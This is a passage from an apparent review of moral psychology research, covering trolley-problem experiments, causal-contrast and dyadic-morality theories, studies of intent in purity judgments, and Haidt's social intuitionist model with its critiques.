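The experiment found that using people as means made no difference, but with only about 40 students in each group, it can rule out a large effect in this story but not a small one. A rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations puts the true gap between the side track and the loop anywhere from about half a standard deviation in the direction double effect predicts to a third of one in the opposite direction. That range includes Feltz and May's average for cases without contact, which was 0.41 when different participants rated them. The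 experiment does show that acting on the victim had a larger effect here than using people as means.

Hauser and colleagues found a difference between their two looping-track cases, which Waldmann and Dieterich attributed to the wording that identifies the heavy object as a man. They argued that comparing a person to an object makes his cruel death easier to imagine and so makes people reluctant to act. Their own looped version gives this some support. It also told readers that the people on the side track would stop the train, but its rating hardly fell, so stating the victims' function does not seem to be enough by itself to make people reluctant. But the two studies differ in other ways, including the question asked, so these results alone cannot show whether the comparison to an object accounts for all of the 16-point gap.

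### Two contrasts

In 2010 Waldmann and Alex Wiegmann made the idea more exact with their double causal contrast theory. They proposed that people make both the wide comparison and the narrow one. The wide comparison, or global contrast, is between the total harm with the act and the total harm without it. The narrow one, or local contrast, is the same comparison limited to the harm directly tied to the thing acted on.

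In Switch, the global contrast is 1:5, since one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if he does not. The local contrast is also 1:5, because the trolley kills them either way. In Footbridge, the global contrast is still 1:5, but the bystander acts on the man instead of the trolley. The man dies if the bystander pushes him, and nobody is harmed through him otherwise, so the local contrast is 1:0. The table also applies these definitions to Loop and Thomson's two hospital cases.

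| Case | Thing acted on | Global contrast | Local contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Trolley | 1:5 | 1:5 |
| Loop | Trolley | 1:5 | 1:5 |
| Footbridge | Man on the bridge | 1:5 | 1:0 |
| Deflecting the fumes | Fumes | 1:5 | 1:5 |
| Making the gas | Gas and its fumes | 1:5 | 1:0 |

The hospital cases are a useful check on the theory because Thomson distinguished them and double effect does not. If the doctors don't make the gas, there are no new fumes and the five die of their illness, so the gas causes no deaths in that case. The theory therefore agrees with Thomson that deflecting the fumes is better than making the gas, without mentioning rights.

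The double contrast theory and double effect make different predictions about Loop. According to the double contrast theory, an unfavourable local contrast should lower a rating whether or not the victim serves as a means, and the local contrast in Loop is as favourable as in Switch. The students' ratings of Loop fit this, but they came before the theory and so are not a new test of it. They are some evidence against double effect as the main source of these verdicts, though it may still have a small influence.

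In this theory, whether people object to moving a potential victim depends on what would have happened to that victim otherwise. Royzman and Baron had claimed in 2002 that people prefer indirect harm to direct harm. In one of their stories, a missile fired by mistake is heading for an airliner. Someone can move a small private jet into the missile's path, or move the airliner behind the jet so that the jet is hit instead. People preferred to move the airliner. Both options move an aircraft full of people and sacrifice the jet. Waldmann and Dieterich explained the preference by focusing on the aircraft that is moved. The jet would have been safe if left alone, while the airliner would have been hit. In the later terms, the local contrast counts against moving the jet and in favour of moving the airliner.

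Waldmann, Wiegmann and Nagel (2017) later made the general claim, in *Causal models mediate moral inferences*, that moral evaluation depends on acts, outcomes and the causal relations between them. These causal relations affect evaluation by shifting attention to how the victims stand in relation to one another.

### Rival explanations

The train story is hard for Greene to explain, because he attributes the strongest disapproval to personal force combined with using a victim as a means. The employee never moves anyone with his own muscles, since his truck pushes cars that push the bus. Yet the students rated this a full point below the loop. He uses the two passengers as a means without personal force in the loop too, so something other than force must account for the gap.

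The trapdoor versions of Footbridge are just as hard for Waldmann and his colleagues to explain. Pushing a man off the bridge and dropping him through a trapdoor are both victim interventions. The two contrasts are 1:5 and 1:0 in both cases, so the theory does not distinguish them. But people approved of the trapdoor far more often than of the push. Most likely, people object to acting on the victim and object more when the act is a shove. Waldmann and Dieterich listed closeness and the agent's intentions among the factors that a complete theory would need besides their own.

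Thomson's principle is harder to tell apart from intervention myopia. It permits both versions in which the employee redirects the train but forbids shoving the bus in front of the train, because that infringes the passengers' rights. The 2007 results would look the same if people tacitly followed her principle and were not short-sighted.

The two explanations make different predictions when a change to the story shifts people's attention but leaves the causes the same. Suppose participants read a version of Footbridge with a long description of the five workers, including their names and families, and little about the man on the bridge. If people usually neglect the five because their attention is elsewhere, approval of pushing should rise. If people follow a rule about what one may do to a person, it should rise much less. The result would also matter outside psychology, since it looks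 like a mistake to give five deaths less weight because they are in the background, but not a mistake to respect a person's rights.

The distinction also complicates the evidence for double effect. In the spilled-bleach case, which Feltz and May offered as an example of the means distinction without violence, diverting the bleach is a threat intervention, while moving someone's book into its path is the equivalent of a victim intervention. Comparing the trapdoor version of Footbridge with Switch involves the same ambiguity. Only cases like the looped track, in which the agent acts on the threat in both conditions, isolate the effect of using a victim as a means, and there the effect has been small or absent.

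### What counts as the thing acted on

All of this depends on identifying the target of the act correctly. The bystander in Switch literally acts on a lever, and the employee literally acts on a truck. The theory works only if people take the target to be the trolley in the first case and the bus, rather than the truck or the row of cars, in the second. The definition of a local contrast doesn't specify how far along the causal chain to look for the target, although these choices seem natural enough.

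Dennis's lever, from Cushman and colleagues' boxcar cases, is less clear. It sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there. The local contrast favours pulling the lever if the target is the boxcar, but not if it is the man. Participants rated Dennis's act more permissible than Evan's, who only drops a man into the boxcar's path, and a defender of the theory could say that Dennis mainly acts on the boxcar. But if the ratings had been reversed, the same defender could have said the target was the man, and the theory predicts very little if its defenders can choose the target after seeing the ratings.

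The solution is to find out separately what people take the target to be. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) proposes a causal theory of why judging one dilemma can change the verdict on the next, and the last of its six experiments examines how people represent the act. The double contrast theory requires an independent measure of this kind. The measure would be most useful for mixed cases such as Dennis's, if researchers took it before anyone had judged whether the act was permissible.

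The samples are also a weakness. The two 2007 experiments had 179 participants in total, all students at one university, and the theory's main tests come from the same group of researchers. Researchers outside the group have used the distinction. *Moral Kinematics*, a study of physical factors in moral judgment, contrasts harm-based with victim-based interventions and reports that people blame harm-based ones less. That summary slightly changes the finding, because the students judged whether someone should act, not how much blame he would deserve afterwards.

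### Longer chains

The two contrasts are based on the number of people harmed with the act and without it, not on the number of steps between the act and the harm. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,302 participants. Participants judged more leniently in stories where a longer chain of events connected the act to its outcome, and in stories where the links were weaker.

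The reason seems to be what the agent could have foreseen. A causal chain reaches its end only if every link holds. If each link holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, a harm one step away follows with probability 0.9 and a harm four steps away with probability of about 0.66. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) describes how people see the connection between act and harm as weaker when it runs through a chain. They therefore think the agent was less able to foresee the harm, which leads them to judge both the act and the agent more mildly.

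Causal proximity had small effects once the experiments controlled for factors that earlier studies had varied along with it. Judgments of both permissibility and responsibility depended much more on whether the agent knew of a causal link at all. This seems sensible, because a person who knows that pulling a lever will kill somebody does not have a much better excuse if the lever works through three machines instead of one.

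*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* found something similar for two people who each contribute to a death. When a further cause came between their acts and the death, participants saw both people as less of a cause and less deserving of punishment, but still judged the later of the two more harshly. One would expect foresight to matter more in these judgments than in judgments of whether an act is permissible.

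Proximity does not explain the 2007 results, because it would have had the opposite effect in the train story. The truck pushes cars, the cars push the bus and the train then hits the bus. This is a longer chain than throwing a switch, yet the students judged it more harshly. The length of the chain might have made the truck version less acceptable for another reason, though. It makes both the rescue and the harm less certain, and a student who doubted that a row of cars could push a bus into the right place would have had a good reason to advise against trying. The students were told what would happen in each case, but readers do not always believe what they are told, as the justifications in Hauser and colleagues' web study showed.

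### Weighing several outcomes

The global contrast also leaves open whether people weighing the two sides just check which number is larger or also consider the margin. Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, tested this with stories in which an act always killed ten and helped one, five, 20 or 100. In one story, a prime minister opens a dam and redirects a river from one mountain village to another. The ten inhabitants who lose the water die of thirst. Some participants read that those who gained the water would otherwise have died in a drought, and others read that they were already well and only became healthier. Parallel stories involved animals and plants.

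The 432 participants rated how morally justified the act was, from 1 to 10. Ratings rose with the number helped, so people did more than check which side was larger. But this effect was modest, at about 6% of the variation, while the difference between saving and improving accounted for about 25%. When the act saved lives, rescuing only one person was rated significantly less justified than rescuing 20 or 100, and no other difference between the numbers was significant. People did not reliably distinguish sacrificing ten people to save five from sacrificing ten to save a hundred. With roughly 54 participants for each number, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results do not support the idea that people treat a global contrast as simple arithmetic.

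Participants also rated how responsible the agent was for the ten deaths. The number of people she helped had no detectable effect on this rating. Saving lives rather than improving them lowered it from 9.12 to 8.09, so participants held her only slightly less responsible when she had a good enough reason.

To explain the ratings of justification, Engelmann and Waldmann treated an act as a set of changes from one state to another. An earlier model by Cohen and Ahn had compared only the value people place on the intact things on either side, which makes saving a village and improving it look the same. In the new model, V is the personal value of a group in a given state, and U is the utility of a change:

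U(saving) = [V(healthy) − V(critical)] + [V(critical) − V(dead)]

U(improving) = V(improved) − V(healthy)

U(act) = U(main effect) + U(side effect)

Saving people both restores them from a critical state to health and prevents their death. If both count as gains, the value of the critical state cancels out, leaving the value of being healthy minus the value of being dead. This is in effect the simpler comparison that Engelmann and Waldmann mention as an alternative. The side effect counts as a loss because ten healthy people die.

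They then asked 250 other people to assign numbers to the states, with a healthy chimpanzee set at 1,000. The utilities calculated from these answers explained 43% of the variation among the average ratings in the 24 versions of the stories. This is a respectable fit for a model whose values came from different people than the judgments, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The utilities correctly ranked saving above improving for people and animals, though not reliably for plants. They failed to show a significant effect of how many were helped, but each person had valued groups of only one size, which may have hidden such an effect.

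Engelmann's thesis reports that a computational model of this kind, which predicts permissibility from the observers' own subjective utilities, later accounted well for judgments in two further experiments. The model still covers only an act's outcomes. Switch and Footbridge have the same outcomes, so it gives them the same utility and cannot explain why people judge them differently. Engelmann and Waldmann suspected that the type of act and the causal path to the outcome also matter, and noted that their sum of utilities could be one component of a theory that includes both. The thesis discusses how one might combine causal relations and utilities in a single formal representation, but leaves building one to future research.

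## Moral agents, moral patients and harm

Causal models represent what causes a harm, but people also care what kind of being causes it and what kind suffers it. Few would condemn a one-year-old for squashing an ant, while almost anyone would condemn a company director for hitting a two-year-old in the face. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, use cases like these to illustrate their claim that people judge an act wrong to the degree that it resembles an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient.

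In this theory, a moral agent is a being that people see as able to do right or wrong, and a moral patient is one they see as able to be wronged or to suffer. Waldmann and Dieterich used "agent" and "patient" differently, and counted a runaway trolley as an agent. Under the definition used here, a trolley cannot be an agent because it has no intentions.

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012), the first full statement of the theory, drew on a survey in which people rated the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and others. The ratings varied along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Respondents saw a lot of both in adults, mostly experience in animals, and mostly agency in God. They held beings more responsible the more agency they saw in them and gave them more rights the more experience they saw,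 so a puppy can be a victim but not a culprit.

### What makes an act seem wrong

Schein and Gray think moral condemnation needs three ingredients: a norm violation, a negative feeling and perceived harm. A norm violation is a departure from how people expect others to behave or think they should. It isn't enough by itself, since giving a stranger a million dollars is unexpected but nobody minds. Adding a negative feeling isn't enough either. Someone who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, yet few would say he deserves punishment, because the act doesn't seem harmful.

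Their definition of harm is narrower than the ordinary one because it requires an intentional agent, so earthquakes don't count. It is also much broader, because the harm only has to be perceived and the patient can be a soul, a nation or the environment. For example, some Brahmans in India consider it gravely wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. An outsider sees no victim, but these Brahmans believe that the meal condemns the father's soul to suffer.

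The ingredients overlap, since an obvious harm such as murder also breaks a norm and upsets people. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, later divided the negative feeling into bodily arousal and appraisals of the act, such as how disgusting it is. The claim about harm has also become more moderate. In 2012 Gray and colleagues held that people understand all moral transgressions as intention plus suffering. The 2018 version allows exceptions but predicts that they will be rare and take effortful reasoning to maintain.

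### Agents or patients

If people understand moral events through two roles, agent and patient, seeing someone in one role should make it harder to see them in the other. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, reported this pattern across seven studies. Participants saw people who did good or evil as less vulnerable to having either done to them, and saw the recipients of good or evil as less capable of doing either. Heroes and villains are both agents in this account, and Schein and Gray use typecasting to explain why people regard both as insensitive to pain and why they blame victims less than heroes for the same misdeed.

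Typecasting is consistent with the finding that people credit ordinary adults with both agency and experience. The survey compared kinds of beings, while typecasting concerns how people see someone who has taken a role in a moral event.

The evidence for typecasting is mixed. Researchers who planned a replication considered the original samples too small and objected to the use of single rating items. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which participants attributed less agency to people who had harmed others, whereas typecasting predicts more. In two of the studies, this held after controlling for how likeable the person seemed. Part of the conflict may arise because "agency" can mean either self-control or the capacity to do wrong. A man who loses his temper and beats someone up has shown little self-control, but he is still capable of doing wrong.

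Participants in the six studies also gave harmful people less moral standing. This fits the other half of typecasting, but ordinary disapproval would have the same effect. Heroes are a better test, because people do not disapprove of them but should still see them as less vulnerable if the theory is right.

### Filling in the victim

When people see only a moral agent or only a moral patient, they may also infer the other, which the theory calls dyadic completion. After a natural disaster, some look for an agent and blame God. People also infer causal links. In one experiment, participants held a driver more causally responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry.

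The most important case is an offensive act with no obvious victim. In a 2014 experiment that Schein and Gray describe, participants rated how immoral various acts were and whether they had victims. The acts were clearly harmful (such as murder), clearly harmless (such as taking the bus), or offensive but apparently victimless (such as rubbing faeces on a Bible). Half the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the rest had to answer quickly from the gut. The hurried group perceived more harm. If people found victims only through reasoning, hurrying should have made them perceive less.

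In another experiment, which included no questions about victims, participants read about acts such as desecrating a Bible and then looked at pictures of children. They saw more suffering in the children, but not more boredom, which makes a bad mood a less likely explanation. Anger would have been a stricter comparison, because boredom is only mildly unpleasant.

Haidt has argued that people mention harm mainly to justify a verdict they have already reached. These experiments suggest that people can perceive harm without slow reasoning, but they do not show that perceiving harm produced the verdict. In dyadic completion, people infer harm from wrongness, so they could think of a victim almost instantly, but only after judging the act wrong.

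Evidence for the opposite direction comes from sentences with made-up verbs, such as "John gished Mary". Participants judging under time pressure condemned John more if the sentence mentioned Mary, if he gished her intentionally rather than accidentally, and if she cried rather than laughed. Since "gish" has no meaning, the condemnation must have come from the rest of the sentence. Schein and Gray think the two influences form a loop, in which an act that seems slightly harmful comes to seem slightly wrong, then more harmful, and so on.

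### A template or a rule

Schein and Gray describe the pair of agent and patient as a fuzzy template, like most people's idea of a dog. The typical dog has fur and barks, but some dogs are hairless and others hardly bark. Likewise, an act can match the template more or less closely, and no sharp line separates wrong from permissible. Mikhail instead defines battery by a list of conditions, and an act that fails any one of them is not battery.

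As evidence for a template, they report that people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder as harmful, about 700 for adultery, 800 for lying and 850 for gossip. The order was the same when people classified the acts as immoral. When 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind, over 90% named something with a clear victim, such as murder or theft. But categories with exact definitions show similar gradients. People rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are odd. Someone applying a strict rule against intentional harm could likewise recognise murder faster than gossip.

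The made-up verbs are more informative because participants could not have compared gishing with remembered cases that adults had punished. They responded to who acted on whom, whether it was on purpose and how it ended, which is the kind of abstract structure that a rule needs. But tears are a familiar sign of wrongdoing, and a reader could react to them without representing much structure.

A better test would vary intention, causation and suffering in the same experiment, with several levels of each. If people apply a strict rule that wrongness requires both intention and damage, intention should make no difference when there is no damage, and ratings should drop sharply when either condition is not met. If people add up resemblances to a template, each feature should matter on its own, and severe suffering should partly make up for doubtful intention. Some templates would be harder to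 distinguish from rules, because features can count for more in combination, as personal force and the use of a victim did in Greene and colleagues' footbridge experiments.

The trolley cases Switch and Footbridge both fit the template, since each has an intentional agent, a dead patient and a causal link between them. The template alone therefore doesn't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Schein and Gray could answer that the link is more obvious in a push, much as people condemn a drug company less for raising a price through an intermediary than for doing so directly. But the template also leaves out the five people who are saved. Schein and Gray suggest that people accept some harms, such as killing an enemy in war, because they see them as helpful overall. To judge that, people must compare the harm with and without the act, in addition to applying the template.

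### Purity and loyalty

In moral foundations theory, Haidt and colleagues distinguish concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and reject the view that harm is the standard common to all moral judgments. In stronger versions of the theory, each concern has its own module, a specialised mental mechanism that responds to one kind of input. According to the theory, someone might condemn burning the national flag in private as disloyal, or sex with a dead chicken as impure, without regard to whether it hurts anyone.

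Proponents of dyadic morality reply that people who condemn these acts do see harm in them. In a 1993 survey of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 64% thought consensual incest deserved punishment, and 59% identified someone it harmed. In another study, perceived harm correlated at 0.70 with condemnation of impure acts such as rolling in urine. Conservatives who judged disloyalty worse than unfairness also judged it more harmful. Ratings of harm and purity violations correlate above 0.87. Haidt has compared the foundations to taste buds, and Schein and Gray say that, on this comparison, such a high correlation is like pure sugar tasting salty.

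Their theory predicts such correlations, but they cannot show that harm is the basis of the judgments. If condemning an act makes people see harm in it, as dyadic completion requires, the correlation would appear even if a separate sense of purity had produced the condemnation. High correlations between kinds of violation might also arise because some participants are stricter than others about everything.

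Another problem is that "harm" is so broad. Schein and Gray allow that people may treat purity itself as something vulnerable that an act can damage, leading to suffering. If damage to purity counts as harm, every impure act has a victim by definition. This part of their theory therefore risks fitting any result, which is their own criticism of weaker versions of moral foundations theory. A fair test would leave purity out of the measure of harm, change people's beliefs about whether an impure act hurts anyone while keeping the act equally impure, and measure whether their verdicts change.

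### Intent and impure acts

Pluralists can also accept that people see harm in all kinds of wrongs and look for other differences in how people judge harmful and impure acts. The best-studied candidate is the role of intent. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found in 2011 that people judged accidentally poisoning a colleague's coffee to be far less wrong than doing it deliberately, but the difference was much smaller for impure acts such as eating one's dead dog. If an agent's intentions hardly matter for impure acts, pairing an agent with a patient is a poor model of how people judge them.

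Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur, in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, found a flaw in the dog story. In the accidental version, the eater thinks the meat is beef, but his partner deliberately froze the family dog for food, and readers may have been condemning that. They wrote 14 better-matched sets of stories. In one, Jason bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass, and he either notices them or does not. The 237 participants judged accidents much less wrong than deliberate acts, both for harmful and for disgusting acts, and the difference between the two kinds of act was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). A second study, with 401 people, found that intent also had a large effect for more unusual acts, such as drinking urine.

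In 2026 Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated the first of these studies with 226 people and 70 sets of stories. Because the stories are also a sample, they calculated that the original study, with only 14 sets, had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. In the new study the difference was significant, at 0.27 standard deviations. The table shows how far average wrongness ratings fell when an act was accidental. The last row is calculated from the overall effect of intent and the difference between the two kinds of act.

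| Study | Fall for harmful acts | Fall for impure acts |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe | 4.63 | 1.01 |
| Kupfer and colleagues | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Sweetman and McManus | about 2.4 | about 1.9 |

Both later studies found a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale. When Sweetman and McManus re-analysed the 2020 data with a model that does not assume equal distances between points on the scale, the gap became significant there too (p = 0.04), although their Bayesian tests of the same data were inconclusive. Participants found impure acts weirder than harmful ones, but adjusting for weirdness barely changed the result.

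Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, still conclude that intent matters equally for harmful and impure acts when the stories give matching information about it, and they cite a similar result from Iran, where purity is an important value. They point out that a stabbing horrifies witnesses whether or not it was deliberate, but their moral judgment depends heavily on whether it was. Disgust could likewise be unaffected by intent while the moral judgment still depends on it. This argument explains well why intent has a large effect for both kinds of act, but "equally" now looks slightly too strong, because in the larger set of stories intent mattered about four-fifths as much for impure acts as for harmful ones.

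The remaining gap is also a problem for dyadic morality. Schein and Gray had attributed the earlier findings to severity. They argued that murder is worse than incest, so intent, as one element of harm, should matter more for murder. But participants in the new study rated the harmful and impure acts as equally harmful overall. Sweetman and McManus think their results rule out strictly separate modules, but fit either loosely separate ones or a single system that works somewhat differently for different content. They add that researchers have formal models, such as Mikhail's, of how people represent and judge harmful acts, but little idea of what rules or representations might govern judgments of impure ones.

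## The claim that intuition comes first

Researchers have found it harder to identify rules behind judgments of impure acts than behind judgments of harm. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with an impure act. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, and keep it secret. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the two will be hurt, although the story rules this out, and many end up saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt thinks most moral judgment happens in this order, with the verdict first and the reasons afterwards.

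### Six links between two people

Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity in which a person works through information about people to reach a moral judgment. It takes effort, and the person is aware of at least some of the steps. A moral intuition comes without awareness of any steps and carries a feeling of approval or disapproval. Haidt counts both as forms of cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

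His social intuitionist model has six links. The table describes them for two friends, Ana and Ben, who are discussing something a colleague did.

| Link | What happens | How common Haidt thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgment | Ana hears what the colleague did and at once finds it wrong | The usual source of verdicts |
| 2. Post hoc reasoning | Ana looks for arguments for the verdict she already has | Common when she has to justify herself |
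| 3. Reasoned persuasion | Ana's arguments give Ben a new intuition | Part of ordinary moral talk, though arguments often fail |
| 4. Social persuasion | Ben comes to share Ana's verdict simply because she holds it | Common, especially among friends |
| 5. Reasoned judgment | Ana reasons her way to a verdict that goes against her intuition | Rare, except perhaps among philosophers |
| 6. Private reflection | Ana imagines the colleague's position and has a new intuition that conflicts with her first | Uncommon, and likeliest when her intuitions already conflict |

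Haidt denies that people's private reasoning usually causes their own verdicts. He thinks reasons do change minds, but mostly other people's, by getting them to see a case differently. His example is the "I Have a Dream" speech, in which Martin Luther King used images more than logic to make white Americans feel that segregation was unjust. Haidt does not claim that people ought to trust their intuitions, which he says can lead to disastrous public policy.

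Haidt also allows that intuitions have structure, describing them as the output of a largely unconscious set of "interlinked moral concepts", partly innate and partly shaped by culture. Mikhail's act tree could therefore describe what happens within the first link in Haidt's model. The two disagree about what the concepts are like, since Haidt thinks people build many of them from bodily experience, for example by extending the idea of contaminated food to moral purity.

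### Four reasons to doubt private reasoning

Haidt's first premise is that people evaluate each other quickly and automatically. In the experiments he cites, people react emotionally to a word or a face within a quarter of a second, and they form almost the same impression of someone after watching for five seconds as after watching for much longer. But thinking can come between a first reaction and a judgment, at least when people have something to gain from being accurate. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, describes an experiment in which participants listened to an elderly woman describe herself. Those who thought their chance of a cash prize depended on working with her relied less on stereotypes of old people. They were also slower at a second task, which suggests that avoiding the stereotype took effort. Most of this evidence, on both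 sides, concerns impressions of people rather than judgments of acts.

The second premise is that people reason like lawyers defending a client. Students with strong opinions about the death penalty, for instance, accepted research that supported their view and criticized research that did not. But biased reasoning can still affect a verdict. Fine cites a study in which people who had heard that introverts succeed rated themselves as more introverted, but their ratings still depended on their actual scores. Likewise, someone who wants to excuse a friend but cannot find an excuse may blame him. The premise also assumes that people already have a verdict to defend, so it cannot explain where the verdict came from.

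Haidt next argues that people cannot observe what produced their judgments, so they make up plausible reasons. In one experiment, participants who took a dummy pill and were told it caused the same symptoms as electric shocks tolerated four times as much shock as participants without the pill. They had apparently blamed the pill for their racing hearts, but only a quarter of them said so. The others invented explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios. In a moral example, young children may say that an act is wrong because it gets punished, but also say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, so they cannot be using the rule they state. They might still be using another rule, so this example supports defenders of tacit rules as much as it supports Haidt. Fine adds that people need to invent reasons only if they cannot observe the real ones. When conscious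 reasoning has produced a verdict, they may be able to report that reasoning correctly.

The last premise is that moral behaviour depends more on emotion than on skill in reasoning. Psychopaths understand that their actions hurt others but don't care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the bridge of the nose, make disastrous decisions in real life and show no bodily response to disturbing pictures. This is good evidence that people need feelings to act well. But Haidt also reports that these patients know the moral rules and solve hypothetical dilemmas normally. If so, people can reach ordinary moral verdicts with very little feeling, which is a problem for a theory in which feelings are part of the usual cause.

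These four premises make it plausible that many verdicts are intuitive, but Haidt claims that reasoning rarely causes verdicts, and none of the premises measures how often it does. He proposed testing this more directly by occupying people's attention while they judge. If he is right, they should give worse justifications but the same verdicts.

### Adding a feeling of disgust

Another way to test whether feelings cause verdicts is to give people a feeling unrelated to the act they are judging. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) told easily hypnotised people that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and would forget having been told. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half. The participants then rated six stories about wrongdoing. One was about a congressman who "will take bribes" in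 one version and "is often bribed" in the other.

The analysis covered only the 45 of 64 participants who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acts 73.9 for wrongness when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. Their disgust ratings rose much more, from 43.1 to 68.0. In a second experiment, with 63 people, wrongness ratings rose only from 69.6 to 73.4. That difference was significant on a test that limits the influence of extreme ratings, but not on the standard one (p = 0.09).

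The second experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, tries to choose discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 2.7 on average without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. One participant explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob". Both remarks are examples of post hoc reasoning, because Dan had done nothing to deserve them. Still, an average of 14 is close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so most participants probably did not condemn him.

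Other researchers tried to produce the same effect with foul smells, filthy desks and unpleasant film clips. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. With an effect of that size, about 54% of disgusted participants would judge more harshly than the average control participant, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

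Even this may be too high. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. Landy and Goodwin then corrected the published average by estimating how many unfavourable results were missing and filling them in. This added ten studies and lowered the average to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. Such corrections rest on assumptions about which studies go missing, so they cannot rule out a very small effect. But in one failed replication, which used almost the same method as the hypnosis study, researchers conditioned people to feel disgust at the word "part", and stories containing the word seemed no more wrong to them than stories without it.

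People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral wrongs more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation in data from 72,443 people. This does not show that disgust causes the severity. In four studies, *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity predicts judgments that have nothing to do with morality. The correlation may arise just because some people react strongly to everything.

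The damage to Haidt's model depends on what he means by an intuition. In 2001 he cited early results of the hypnosis study as a direct manipulation of the first link, and that evidence now looks very weak. But the model mainly concerns feelings that the act itself arouses, and people might ignore an unrelated feeling while relying on a relevant one. This is harder to test, because changing how people feel about an act usually means changing the facts of the case. One study that Landy and Goodwin describe avoided the problem by setting two feelings against each other. Participants read about someone who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would cause less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This result counts against raw feeling as the source of the verdict, but not against intuition, because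 participants may have judged the harm without conscious reasoning.

### Intuitions trained by reasoning

Some critics accept that most moral judgments are fast but think Haidt overlooks how they became fast. In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, Pizarro and Bloom (2003) argue that earlier reasoning shapes people's intuitions, and that people reason actively about the moral dilemmas in their own lives. For example, someone who gives up meat after reading an argument about animal suffering may find the idea of a steak instantly repellent years later.

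Fine supports the first point with research on prejudice. In one experiment, people who wanted to avoid prejudice rated racist jokes. Those who had said that their reactions to other groups fell short of their own standards judged the jokes more favourably when a second task distracted them. The others, who had reported no such gap, disliked the jokes just as much when distracted. Fine suggests that people in this second group had practised controlling prejudice until the control became automatic. This is possible, but the experiment compared two groups at one time, and the second group may never have had the prejudice. A study that followed people as they changed their minds would be much better evidence.

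If Fine is right, Haidt can still say that today's verdict is an intuition, because he defines intuition only by what a person is aware of at the time. But he would have to give up the idea that private reasoning has little influence on moral judgment. In his model, Ana's reasoning can change her own intuitions, but mostly indirectly, when she argues with Ben and Ben's response affects her. Fine thinks Ana can sometimes change them by herself, if she wants to be accurate and has attention to spare, but leaves open how often people do this.

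Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff criticised the model in 2004. In his reply, *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt said they had accused him of leaving no role for reasoning, reducing social influence to compliance, and ignoring development. He answered that all three charges applied only to a stripped-down version of his model. This is fair, since reasoning appears in four of the model's six links and he wrote at length about how children acquire intuitions. Pérez Zafrilla (2022), in *The Emotional Dog Was a Glauconian Canine*, thinks such misreadings arose partly because Haidt's original article covered individual minds in its first half and the role of groups in its second, which critics tended to overlook.

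Haidt did accept that there were two real disagreements. The first was over how much moral reasoning people do and what it is like, and the second was over whether moral knowledge comes from innate ideas or from learning and reasoning. He proposed three clusters of innate intuitions, concerning sympathy, hierarchy and reciprocity. His position on the first disagreement changed little. In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he rejected a proposal to treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners, citing research on how poorly people reason in everyday life.

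### Railton's learned models

People might also acquire sophisticated intuitions without reasoning consciously at any stage. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 2017 that they use the same general learning abilities for morality as for everything else. On his account, as *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) describes it, experience gives people expectations about situations, agents, acts and outcomes. They use these to build a model of a new case, including what causes what and how good or bad it is, and base their moral judgment on that model. The model covers more than the causal contrasts that Waldmann and Wiegmann proposed, because it includes what sort of person would do such a thing.

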